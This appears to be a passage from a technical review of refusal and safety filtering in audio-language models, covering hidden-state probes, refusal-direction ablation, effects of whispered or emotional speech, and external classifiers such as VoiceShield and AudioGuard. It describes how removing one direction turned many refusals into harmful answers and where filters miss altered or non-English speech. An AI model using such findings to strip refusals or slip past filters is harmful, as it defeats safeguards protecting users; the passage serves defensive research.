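Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested six audio-language models, including Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and Voxtral. They collected harmful recordings that got unsafe answers and harmless recordings that got safe ones. For each recording, they took the hidden state at the last input position, just before the answer begins, from every layer of the language model. They trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on held-out recordings.

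They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With scores $s_i$ for $n_+$ harmful recordings and $t_j$ for $n_-$ harmless ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=t_j]\Big),$$

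where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose three harmful recordings score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful recording has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would block nothing, but the AUROC would still be 0.89.

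To measure refusal, Liao and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the hidden state at each earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives a probability for every possible next token. They summed the probabilities of the tokens that begin a refusal, then averaged that sum over every step of the answer.

In Qwen2-Audio, harm became easier to detect through the middle and late layers, but the probability of words that begin a refusal stayed near zero even in the late layers. Liao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the other five models. They call this mismatch the risk-to-refusal gap and conclude that the models recognise the harm but fail to refuse.

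The low refusal probability in this result is largely due to how Liao and colleagues chose the recordings. Every harmful recording in the test had already drawn an unsafe answer, so refusal openers were likely to have a low probability. Averaging over the whole answer lowers it further. If a model gives refusal openers a probability of 1 at the first token of a 20-token refusal and almost 0 afterwards, the average is only about 0.05. The measure does respond to refusals, since it rose sharply when they added a defence that strengthens refusals. But harmful recordings that the same models refused without the defence would be a better baseline.

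The probes may have detected differences between the recordings that are easier to pick up than harm. The harmful recordings came from three collections of attacks, which include processed audio, translated requests and dialogues between several speakers. The harmless recordings used to train the defence were synthetic readings of ordinary requests. If the probes used the same recordings, they could have scored well by distinguishing a dialogue from a single synthetic voice. Many of the attacks also change the wording, so even a perfect probe wouldn't isolate the effect of altered sound.

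Some evidence suggests that the probes learned more than such quirks. The defence, which uses the same kind of signal, still worked on a collection that Liao and colleagues had left out of its training. However, they drew its harmless training examples from the same sources each time, so a signal that mainly distinguished those sources from attacks could also have worked on the left-out collection.

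Probes on text models have learned superficial patterns of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of seven text models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on requests from the datasets used in training. On two unfamiliar datasets of harmful requests, they caught at most 43.4%, and in one case none.

Wang, Wei and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. A classifier on Llama 3.1 8B that had been 99.5% accurate on the original test labelled about 79% of the harmless rewrites as malicious. When the researchers also changed the phrasing of those rewrites, the classifier got 96% right. It had evidently learned a lot about how test requests are phrased. Liao and colleagues' probes may have learned more than phrasing, but a high AUROC can't establish that.

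Even in a carefully balanced test, a probe can identify harmful requests when the model itself does not distinguish them from harmless ones. A model that answers a harmful request in detail must hold the content of that request somewhere in its hidden states, and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn from the labels which subjects are harmful. The probe can then succeed even though the model lacks the harm signal that should trigger refusal.

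### Readable information need not affect the answer

A small numerical example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the problem clear, and it carries over easily to refusal. Let $z$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the model has only two possible outputs, with these logits (scores before conversion to probabilities):

$$\ell_{\text{answer}}=0,\qquad \ell_{\text{refuse}}=z-2.$$

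The refusal logit is −1 for a harmful request and −2 for a harmless one. Both are below 0, so a model that always picks the likelier output answers both kinds of request. Yet the refusal logit separates the two kinds perfectly, so a probe that reads it has an AUROC of 1.

In this example, the harm raises the probability of refusal from 12% to 27%, which isn't enough to change the answer. If the refusal logit were instead −2 for both kinds of request, and the hidden state still contained $z$, the probe on the hidden state would again have an AUROC of 1, but the harm would have no effect on refusal. A developer would want to strengthen the existing connection between $z$ and refusal in the first case and create one in the second, but can't tell from the AUROC which case applies.

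This happens in real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of language models, notes that hidden states can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) found that some audio-language models make poor use of information about tone of voice. They gave DeSTA2.5 spoken questions and statements with the same or nearly the same words. Its hidden states separated the two perfectly, but the model called every clip a statement unless a written cue revealed the difference.

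Peng and Nuchged tested 11 combinations of a model and a set of recordings, using four models. In seven of them, the model's answers reflected only some or none of the information that the researchers could read from its hidden states. The tests covered intonation and emotion, so they can't show that models ignore harm. But they make Liao and colleagues' interpretation plausible, because models that process speech can represent something correctly and still answer as if it weren't there.

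### Removing one direction at a time

Foo and Lee's experiment, which removed one direction at a time from the hidden states, tests what refusal depends on. They define the refusal margin, the model's lean towards refusing a request $x$, from the logits $z_i$ of the first output token:

$$G(x)=\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{R}}\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}}\exp(z_j)}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The margin is the logarithm of the odds of a refusal opening against a compliant one, so a margin of 0 means that the two are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's starting margin of 6.85 means that a refusal opening is about 940 times as likely as a compliant one.

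At each layer, Foo and Lee took the average hidden state $\mu_H$ for harmful requests and $\mu_B$ for harmless ones, and used the difference as the direction to remove:

$$r=\frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_B\rVert},\qquad h_\perp=h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

They then rescaled $h_\perp$ to the length of the original $h$ and let the model continue. In the main test, they computed the directions from some categories of harm and measured the effect on four others, so the result wouldn't depend on having seen similar requests.

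| Place of removal in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in margin | Odds of a refusal opening divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | −0.013 | 1.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | 12 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | 1,200 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | 9,800 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | 230 |

Removing random directions never changed the margin by more than 0.02. Harmful and harmless requests could be distinguished almost perfectly at every language-model layer tested, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, so AUROC alone gave no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 8. Yet removing the direction at layer 8 hardly affected refusal.

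Layer 8 may still contribute more than its individual figure indicates. When Foo and Lee removed the directions from layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, possibly because the later layers could no longer make up for the loss at layer 8. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this test can't confirm that explanation. Removing directions layer by layer shows where the margin depends on them, but not where the model works out that it should refuse.

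The sound clearly matters despite the connector's tiny effect, because replacing the encoder's whole output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 clips. At the connector, the information may be spread over many audio vectors in a form that one direction doesn't capture. Foo and Lee removed 16 dimensions there and got only 2% of the effect at layer 16, but that test could also have missed a more complicated pattern.

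Two other tests add to the removal evidence for layer 16. After removing the direction, Foo and Lee restored each request's original coordinate along it, a single number, and recovered 95% of the lost margin. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24. So changing this one coordinate can push the model's first token towards refusal or away from it.

It is less clear that the coordinate represents harm. The direction may partly capture the difference between templated harmless requests and naturally worded harmful ones. Without the templates, the effect at layer 16 fell by about three quarters, to 1.79. An effect of that size still divides the odds of a refusal opening by six, and it is far larger than the effect of 0.03 at layer 8. The difference in wording probably also helped the probe reach its near-perfect AUROC, much as phrasing helped the classifiers on text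 models.

Speech and text largely share the direction, whatever it represents. The direction computed from typed requests worked almost fully on spoken ones, while one computed from speech had 73% of the effect on text. The two directions are similar but not identical, at about 40 degrees apart. Shared wording doesn't explain all of this, because removing the direction had 75% as much effect on 47 spoken requests that Foo and Lee had reworded as it had on the original wording. The model may form an internal transcript of the speech and then apply the refusals it learned from text, as Billa's experiments also suggest.

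Foo and Lee also removed a direction in the middle or late layers of four models, let the models write full answers, and counted how many former refusals became harmful answers.

| Model | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
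| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The models' different starting points may explain part of the difference. Subtracting the changes would leave Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral slightly below zero, where a compliant opening is more likely, and the other two above zero. The subtraction is only a rough guide because the figures come from separate runs. It also doesn't explain why DeSTA2.5 gave no harmful answers, even though it would end up closer to zero than Ultravox. A model that opens with "Sure" can still refuse in its next sentence.

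Liao and colleagues found that an observer could tell harmful recordings from harmless ones in the middle and late layers. We can read the risk-to-refusal gap as the model recognising the harm and then failing to refuse only if we know that this same difference produces refusals when speech is clean. But Foo and Lee found that in Qwen2.5-Omni, an equally readable difference at layer 8 had almost no effect by itself.

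But we can't tell from Foo and Lee's study which of the two explanations is right either, because all its recordings are plain synthetic speech. When the speaker whispers or a train goes past, the coordinate at layer 16 could shrink, or it could stay intact while a later step fails.

### How the refusal signal changes

In an exploratory analysis of Qwen2-Audio, Qian and Li computed a refusal direction and measured how far the hidden states for different deliveries lay along it. Neutral speech averaged +0.42, fast speech −0.18, commanding speech −0.24 and panicked speech −0.31. On a separate set of 200 examples, emotional delivery also moved the hidden states at layer 14 away from the centre of the refused requests, lowering their cosine similarity to that centre from 0.92 to 0.65.

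Qian and Li then intervened on one attention head, a component that lets the model combine information from different positions. They had picked it from 784 candidates using 60% of the data and tested it on the rest. Restoring its activity to a benign state made harmful answers less frequent, while a random replacement changed little. Restoring it halfway had an intermediate effect. They give no rates for these tests and describe the whole analysis as "hypothesis-generating rather than definitive".

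Both explanations predict a weaker refusal signal. If a panicked voice keeps the model from detecting the harm, nothing triggers a refusal, and the hidden state moves away from the refusal direction. The hidden state moves the same way if the model detects the harm but fails to act on it. Qian and Li also mention other possible causes, including unfamiliar speech and a tendency to treat a distressed caller as someone who needs immediate help.

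The size of the shift isn't closely related to how often the model gives unsafe answers, either. Commanding speech moved the hidden states further than fast speech did but drew slightly fewer unsafe answers, though the commanding recordings also used a different speaker. We would need the same measurements for harmless requests to interpret the shifts. If panic shifts the hidden states equally for those, it may affect the model's response to the voice in general, without specially affecting how the model represents harm.

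Emotional wording in text seems to have a different effect. *EmoRSS* (2026) finds that, inside text models, it moves harmless requests towards refusal but barely moves harmful ones. So if an emotional voice does weaken refusals, emotion in general probably isn't the cause.

Roh and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless recordings weakens a model's ability to refuse. In both models they examined, the signal along the refusal direction collapsed in layers 20 to 26, and the collapse was larger in versions that gave more harmful answers. They say the models still detect harm, largely because fine-tuning left the audio encoder unchanged. But if recognising harm depends heavily on the language model's own layers, fine-tuning could have damaged that ability too.

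Their refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni also rests on very little data. They computed it as the difference between the average of the requests the model refused and the average of those it answered. The model refused 519 requests and answered only one, so any peculiarity of that one request became part of the direction. The result for Audio Flamingo 3 is more reliable because that model refused 480 requests and answered 40.

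*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) provides the best argument that altered input may hide the harm from the model. It reports that non-text input shifts a model's hidden states and brings harmful and harmless requests closer together along a refusal direction computed from text. Larger shifts were associated with more harmful answers. When the researchers counteracted the shift, the separation returned and the models became safer, which they interpret as a recovery of the ability to recognise harm. This is stronger evidence than a probing result because they changed the hidden states and saw the behaviour change. However, the result concerns the change from text to non-text input, which includes neutral speech, so it does not show whether altering the speech has a further effect.

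These findings don't necessarily contradict Liao and colleagues. Harmful and harmless requests could lie close together along the direction that drives refusal but far apart along another. A probe can use any direction, so it would easily detect the difference. Whether this counts as recognising the harm depends partly on the definition. For safety, it is more useful to know whether the model has a harm signal that would trigger a refusal in its later layers if it were strong enough.

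### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could answer that question by applying the same interventions to matched clean and altered recordings. Both recordings in a pair would have the same words and speaker, and listeners would confirm that both are intelligible. The relevant pairs are those where the model refuses the clean recording but gives a harmful answer to the altered one. Harmless requests, also recorded in clean and altered versions, would serve as a comparison.

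Researchers would compute a harm direction and a refusal direction from other clean recordings, then keep both fixed. If they fitted new directions to the altered speech, they would face the same problem as with probes, which can find a difference that the model doesn't use. They could check the harm direction with Zhao and colleagues' added question. Shifting the model's representation of a harmless spoken request along that direction should change its answer about whether the request could cause harm.

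The main step would be to copy one coordinate at a time from the clean run into the altered one. If the alteration hides the harm, restoring the harm coordinate should bring the refusal back. If the harm coordinate has survived, restoring it should change little, and refusal should return only when the researchers restore the refusal coordinate in a later layer. They could express the result as the share of the lost margin that each replacement recovers:

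$$\rho=\frac{G_{\text{restored}}-G_{\text{altered}}}{G_{\text{clean}}-G_{\text{altered}}}$$

For example, if the margin is 6 for the clean recording, −1 for the altered one and 4.6 after the replacement, then $\rho=5.6/7=0.8$.

Peng and Nuchged ran a similar test for tone of voice. They ran a model on one recording, took the hidden state at the position where the answer begins, and inserted it into the run for a matched recording with the opposite tone. On one set of emotional recordings, all 16 replacements across four models shifted the answers in the predicted direction. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) also changed a model's internal activity while it processed altered speech, but as a defence rather than a test of the cause.

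Replacing the whole hidden state, as Peng and Nuchged did, wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations. In the model's late layers, the hidden state already contains the decision to refuse, so copying all of it would restore the refusal whichever explanation is right. Replacing the harm and refusal coordinates separately avoids this problem, provided the two directions are far enough apart at the layers in question.

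The harmless recordings help show whether a replacement that restores refusals also makes the model refuse everything in an altered voice. This could happen because when Peng and Nuchged pushed hidden states far enough towards one tone of voice, some recordings with the opposite tone changed category as well. Copying the harm coordinate from a clean harmless request into its altered version should leave the model willing to answer.

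Fast speech produces fewer audio vectors than slow speech, so the positions in the two runs don't line up. Researchers could restrict the replacements to the last audio vector and the formatting tokens after it, which are the same in both runs. They would also have to judge complete answers, because DeSTA2.5 kept refusing despite a large change in the margin.

Finding enough suitable pairs may be harder than running the interventions, because newer models' refusals change little when only the voice changes. Qian and Li's panicked recordings would supply at least 34 requests on which Qwen2-Audio went from a safe answer to an unsafe one, but Qian and Li have withheld the audio. Researchers should report $\rho$ for each request as well as the average. An average of 0.5 for the harm coordinate could mean that every alteration removes half the harm signal, or that half the requests lose the signal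 completely while the rest keep it and the model still stops refusing.

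## Classifiers that check the transcript, the sound or both

An external classifier checks the recording separately from the model it protects, so it can block a harmful request whether the model would have missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. But the classifier has to detect the harm in the same whispered, hurried or noisy speech, and it may do no better than the model.

Developers have tried three main designs: a text classifier that checks a transcript, a classifier that uses features of the sound, and an audio-language model prompted or trained to act as a judge.

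### Text classifiers on a transcript

In the simplest design, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a text classifier labels the transcript, for example as "safe" or "fraud", usually with a score. As in a cascade, the voice can affect the result only by changing the transcript, which is an advantage when the words alone reveal the harm.

The design fails when the recogniser misses a dangerous word that the protected model picks up, which could easily happen with whispered speech. The opposite mismatch is less serious. If the recogniser transcribes the request correctly but the model can't interpret it, the filter blocks a request that would probably have received a useless answer anyway.

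A transcript filter also fails when the danger is in the voice or the background. A sexual sentence is far more serious in a child's voice than in an adult's, but a transcript doesn't show how old the speaker sounds. It also leaves out sounds such as gunshots and screams.

Liao and colleagues tested a transcript-based defence on Qwen2-Audio, with very uneven results. With the defence, the unsafe-response rate barely changed on one set of attacks (12.55% to 12.15%), almost doubled on another (16.70% to 31.09%), and fell on dialogues between several speakers (42.45% to 3.17%).

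Those results are poor evidence about transcript classifiers, because a filter that only blocks requests can't make a model give more harmful answers. Liao and colleagues describe the defence as preprocessing with Whisper and mention no text classifier, so the transcript probably went to Qwen2-Audio. A clean transcript may have made some disguised requests easier for the model to follow, and it may have helped the model apply its text-based refusals to the dialogues. The experiment seems to test a change to the model's input rather than a separate filter.

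### Classifiers on audio features

VoiceShield skips the transcript and classifies the output of an audio encoder. As Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues explain in *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), the software pads or cuts each recording to 30 seconds, and the encoder of a small Whisper model turns it into 1,500 vectors. VoiceShield then averages them:

$$h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of positions. A small network turns $h$ into a probability that the speech is malicious, and the system blocks the request if that probability reaches a threshold (0.2 by default). A transcript is also available, but the decision doesn't use it.

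Averaging gives more weight to whatever runs through the whole recording. If a harmful phrase takes up one second of a ten-second recording, its vectors make up only a tenth of the average, although each vector also reflects some of the surrounding speech. Very short requests may also be harder to detect. A two-second phrase fills 100 of the 1,500 positions, so if the average includes the padding, most of it comes from silence.

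In its developers' own test, VoiceShield missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. Four of the seven missed clips had heavy background noise, and two were shorter than two seconds. The one false alarm involved a non-native accent and two people speaking at once. Eight errors are too few to establish a pattern, but nearly all involved kinds of speech that were rare in the training data, which came mainly from voice actors recording English in a studio.

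VoiceShield did much worse when Feng and colleagues placed it in front of their ten open models. The table gives averages across the models.

| Test | No added defence | With VoiceShield |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plainly spoken | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts, plainly spoken | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Requests inside a role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% |
| Requests among unrelated tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% |
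| Any of 20 speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% |
| Any of 20 signal changes | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% |

The jailbreak prompts add language meant to override a model's rules. VoiceShield stopped nearly all of these prompts, probably because its training data contained many examples of such language, including demands to ignore earlier instructions or reveal a password. Ordinary harmful requests don't contain it. According to Feng and colleagues' timing data, VoiceShield accounted for 46% of the 87 requests that every model ended up rejecting. Even before anyone altered the speech, it therefore blocked at most about 40 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 98% of the malicious clips in its own test.

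The scoring also makes any filter look weaker against repeated attempts, because the filter has to block every version of a request that the model would answer. Suppose there are three such versions and the filter blocks each one 40% of the time. If the blocks are independent, it stops all three only 6.4% of the time ($0.4^3$). Even a filter that blocked each version 90% of the time would let at least one through for 27% of such requests. In practice, a filter that catches one version is more likely to catch the others, so the problem is smaller but still present.

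Language is another likely reason for the poor result on speaking styles, since most of those recordings were translations and VoiceShield was trained only on English. The signal changes kept the English words, and the filter reduced failures on those recordings by about 15%, compared with 38% for plain speech. The scoring rule alone could account for that gap, so the comparison doesn't show that noise or echo makes harmful speech harder for VoiceShield to detect.

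The drop of 1.7 percentage points for speaking styles may be due to chance. In several of the ten models, some failure rates rose by one or two points after Feng and colleagues added the filter. Blocking requests can't raise a failure rate, so the results must vary that much from run to run.

The over-refusal rate rose by 13.6 points, so VoiceShield blocked at least about 14 of the 100 harmless requests. In its own test, it had flagged about 1 in 650 harmless inputs. The rates probably differ because VoiceShield's safe training clips include questions about the weather and requests to set a timer, while JailbreakBench's harmless requests touch on drugs, violence and other sensitive subjects. A classifier trained on everyday requests has little chance to learn that requests about sensitive subjects can be harmless.

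### Reading the protected model's own hidden states

A classifier can avoid a mismatch with the protected model by reading that model's hidden states. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, did this with LLaMA-Omni, a speech model with 8 billion parameters. They first looked for the layer where a recording most closely resembles its own transcript, compared with the transcripts of other recordings:

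$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(a_i,t_i)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(a_i,t_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the average hidden state for recording $i$, and $t_i$ is the average for its transcript. If recordings have a similarity of 0.8 to their own transcripts and 0.3 to the others, $U$ is 0.5. $U$ peaked at layer 21 of 32. Verma and colleagues then trained a small network on that layer's hidden states, using typed requests read aloud by a synthetic voice. The model computes those states anyway, so the check adds almost no delay.

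The method's accuracy ranged from 82.03% to 98.85% on nine spoken test sets. But most of the sets contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The lowest score came from a set of both harmful and harmless online comments, but the method scored 93.2% on the typed versions. The spoken tests mostly used synthetic speech, without noise or strong emotion.

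If the protected model misinterprets a word, this classifier works from the same misinterpretation, but this does limited harm because the model would probably answer the wrong question too. A greater risk is that the classifier learns how test requests are phrased, as probes on text models have done. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, so an outside company can't add it to a closed commercial model.

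### Audio-language models as judges

A developer can also give an audio-language model the recording and a written safety policy, and ask whether the recording violates the policy. The model returns a label and, if asked, a category or an explanation. It can use the words, the voice and the background sound together, and the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. However, this model may have the same weaknesses as the one it protects, especially if both use similar encoders, and generating a written answer takes time.

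Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni for this job in an unrelated project that is also called *OMNIGUARD*. Their judge explains each decision. They measured it by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful recordings that the judge flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The larger version of the judge had an F1 score of 87.8 out of 100 on synthetic readings of typed prompts but only 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of speech labelled for toxic language. GPT-4o, which Zhu and colleagues prompted without extra training, scored 81.6 and 38.7. The two tests define harm differently, and F1 falls when harmful recordings are rarer, so the sound may not explain the whole drop. The trained judge's accuracy on MuTox was still 75.4%.

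Training the judge to explain its decisions improved it only slightly. With labels alone, its average F1 on the two audio tests was 63.7; adding explanations raised it to 65.8. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that writing out an explanation delays the verdict. In a live conversation, a gain of about two points hardly justifies that delay.

SALMONN-Guard, despite its name, is another trained version of Qwen2.5-Omni. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 recordings in which the danger is hard to find in a simple transcript (*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, 2025). Some mix harmful speech with harmless speech, some place harmless speech over the sounds of violence or sex, and others are dialogues. SALMONN-Guard failed on 11.32% of such recordings, while Qwen2.5-Omni without this training failed on 92.83%. SALMONN-Guard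 failed least often, on 5.16%, when the danger was in the background sound.

The abstract gives a failure rate of about 20%, but the detailed results support the lower figure of 11.32%. That overall rate follows from the rates for the three kinds of recording if 1,364 of the recordings are dialogues, the number Liao and colleagues report for the same collection.

SALMONN-Guard also did well on edited speech that wasn't in its training data. It failed on 3% of 1,800 edited recordings, compared with 33% for Qwen2.5-Omni. This is some of the better evidence that a trained judge can handle such edits. SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings in the main test, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often it flagged harmless speech edited in the same ways as the attacks. A classifier that treated every edited recording as an attack would have an equally low failure rate,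 but it would also flag harmless speech distorted by a bad phone line.

### How AudioGuard combines sound and words

AudioGuard (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) runs one classifier on the transcript and another, SoundGuard, on the waveform. SoundGuard builds on a network trained to recognise speakers and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The labels cover children's voices, more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry.

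In the transcript branch, Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the speech. A small language model called TextGuard then scores the transcript for 15 kinds of harmful content, including fraud, self-harm and misinformation.

An operator writes rules that combine the two sets of scores. Let $s_k$ be the score for voice or sound $k$, $c_\ell$ the score for content $\ell$, and $\tau_k$ and $\tau_\ell$ their thresholds. Rule $r$ applies if every score it refers to reaches its threshold:

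$$\phi_r(s,c)=\Big(\bigwedge_{k\in S_r}s_k\ge\tau_k\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigwedge_{\ell\in C_r}c_\ell\ge\tau_\ell\Big)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $S_r$ lists the sounds in the rule, and $C_r$ lists the kinds of content. Suppose a rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A recording that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.6 for sexual content triggers the rule. The same sentence in an adult's voice might score 0.1 and 0.6, which would not trigger it. A rule can also refer to content alone, so that fraud triggers a block in any voice. Each rule leads to an action, such as blocking the request or sending it to a person, and a fixed order of priority settles conflicts between rules.

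A combined rule needs both branches to be right, so it misses a case if either branch does. If each branch detects 90% of the cases it should and their errors are independent, the rule catches 81%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the thresholds. With all of them at 0.5, AudioGuard averaged 86.6% accuracy on its developers' three tests. At 0.3 and 0.7 it averaged just over 80%, but at 0.1 it fell to 35.8% and at 0.9 to 40.4%.

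SoundGuard has labels for risky voices and dangerous sounds, but none for signs of tampering such as added noise, echo, changed speed or computed interference. If an adult who isn't a public figure whispers a harmful request, no sound label clearly applies, so the decision depends on the transcript. AudioGuard therefore works as a transcript filter for most of the altered speech that defeats refusals, and like other transcript filters, it can fail when its recogniser gets the words wrong.

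Kang and colleagues trained TextGuard to tolerate recogniser errors. They converted typed training examples into synthetic speech, transcribed it, and trained the classifier on the transcripts, including their mistakes and missing punctuation. This raised accuracy from 90.2% to 93.6% on one speech test and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another, cutting errors by more than a third on both. The method can teach a classifier to recognise a garbled phrase, but it can't restore a word that the recogniser left out. Clean synthetic speech also causes fewer mistakes than whispering or traffic noise would, and different ones.

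TextGuard was trained in English and performs worse in other languages. On Kang and colleagues' own benchmark, its F1 was 86.2 in English, 69.2 in French and 56.2 in Hindi. It still beat the model it started from in all 17 languages, so some of the benefit of the English training carried over.

### How large AudioGuard's advantage is

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio-language models prompted to act as judges. Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio came closest to AudioGuard. A prediction counted as correct only if the system got both the sound and the content right. The table averages the developers' own three tests separately from four outside ones.

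| System | Own tests | Outside tests | All seven | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 86.6% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 1.423 |
| Gemini 3 | 61.3% | 83.6% | 74.0% | 3.245 |
| GPT-Audio | 47.0% | 82.3% | 67.2% | 2.542 |

AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by 25 points on the developers' own tests but by only 4 on the others. The large lead comes mainly from the voice labels. On the main speech test, TextGuard and Gemini 3 were almost equally accurate at judging the content of the words, at 93.6% and 93.4%.

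The comparison favours AudioGuard in other ways. SoundGuard had trained on thousands of named voices, whereas the general models had to identify public figures without that training. The published prompt asked the general models to identify the speaker and judge whether the content was safe, but gave them no place to report a gunshot or a scream. When Kang and colleagues assembled the benchmark, they kept only unsafe examples that existing transcript-based moderation had failed to flag.

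The difference in speed is equally uncertain because AudioGuard ran on a local graphics processor, while the times for the two commercial models include sending the recording over the internet and receiving a reply.

Some of the accuracy figures can't all be right. On a test of voices made with ElevenLabs, a commercial speech generator, AudioGuard's joint score for sound and content is 89.0%, but its score for sound alone is 79.0%. Every recording that counts towards the joint score must also count towards the sound score, so

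$$P(\text{both right})\le\min\big(P(\text{sound right}),\,P(\text{content right})\big)=\min(0.790,\,0.959)=0.790.$$

The most likely explanation is a misprint. All five competing systems have identical joint and sound scores on the ElevenLabs test, and AudioGuard's joint score of 89.0% appears in several tables, so its sound score may also be 89.0%. If the joint score were 79.0% instead, AudioGuard's overall average would fall from 87.1% to 85.7%, still well ahead of Gemini 3.

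But one misprint can't explain all the discrepancies. On Nemotron, an outside test, AudioGuard's joint score is higher than its content score, at 91.3% against 86.2%. Gemini 3's results have the same problem, at 90.0% against 72.3%. Kang and colleagues may have used different recordings or scoring rules for the two sets of results. AudioGuard's large lead on risky voices would probably remain after a correction, but its four-point lead on the outside tests is too small to rely on.

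Background noise lowered AudioGuard's joint accuracy on the main speech test from 83.2% to 79.3%, a modest loss. This is the only test of altered sound that keeps the rest of the recording fixed. Joint accuracy combines missed content, false alarms and mistakes about the speaker, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that a classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

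$$\frac{95}{95+1{,}998}\approx 4.5\%.$$

If the operator blocks every flagged request, it blocks 21 harmless requests for each harmful one. If people review the flags instead, more than 95% of what they review is harmless speech.

Published tests understate this problem because they contain far more harmful speech than an ordinary service receives. Ranjan and colleagues report that 99.66% of VoiceShield's flags were correct, but nearly a third of their test clips were malicious. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 39% of its flags would be correct. The true share would probably be lower, since Feng and colleagues saw many more false alarms on sensitive subjects.

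For half the flags in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a developer would need to test roughly 3,150 harmless recordings with no false alarms. VoiceShield's test had 647 harmless recordings and SALMONN-Guard's had 400. SALMONN-Guard had no false alarms, but with so few recordings its true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, only 11% of its flags would be correct if it detected 95% of harmful requests.

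A slower second judge can reduce false alarms by reviewing only the flagged requests. If it has the same error rates as the classifier and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, about 90 harmful and 40 harmless requests out of the original 100,000 remain flagged. This raises the share of correct flags to 69%, but the system now misses 10 harmful requests instead of 5. The benefit shrinks if both checks make mistakes on the same accents or noise.

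### What streaming speech adds

A live request may sound harmless until its last word, so an early decision can be wrong even if the classifier has correctly interpreted everything so far. Waiting for the full request delays the answer. VoiceShield needs 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, which is fast enough for conversation. AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds, longer than some voice models take to start speaking, so the operator must either delay the answer or risk having to interrupt it.

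An operator could run the classifier repeatedly while the user speaks, but each check adds a chance of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per check and ten independent checks, the classifier would wrongly flag 18% of harmless requests ($1-0.98^{10}$). Successive checks share most of their audio, so the real figure would be lower, though probably still above 2%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful requests.

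Short pieces of speech are also harder to classify. A transcript filter may receive half a word at the end of a piece, and its recogniser may revise earlier words once it has more context. A classifier that averages audio features has less speech to average, and two of VoiceShield's seven misses were clips shorter than two seconds. Longer pieces avoid some of these problems but let the model receive more of a harmful request before the filter reacts.

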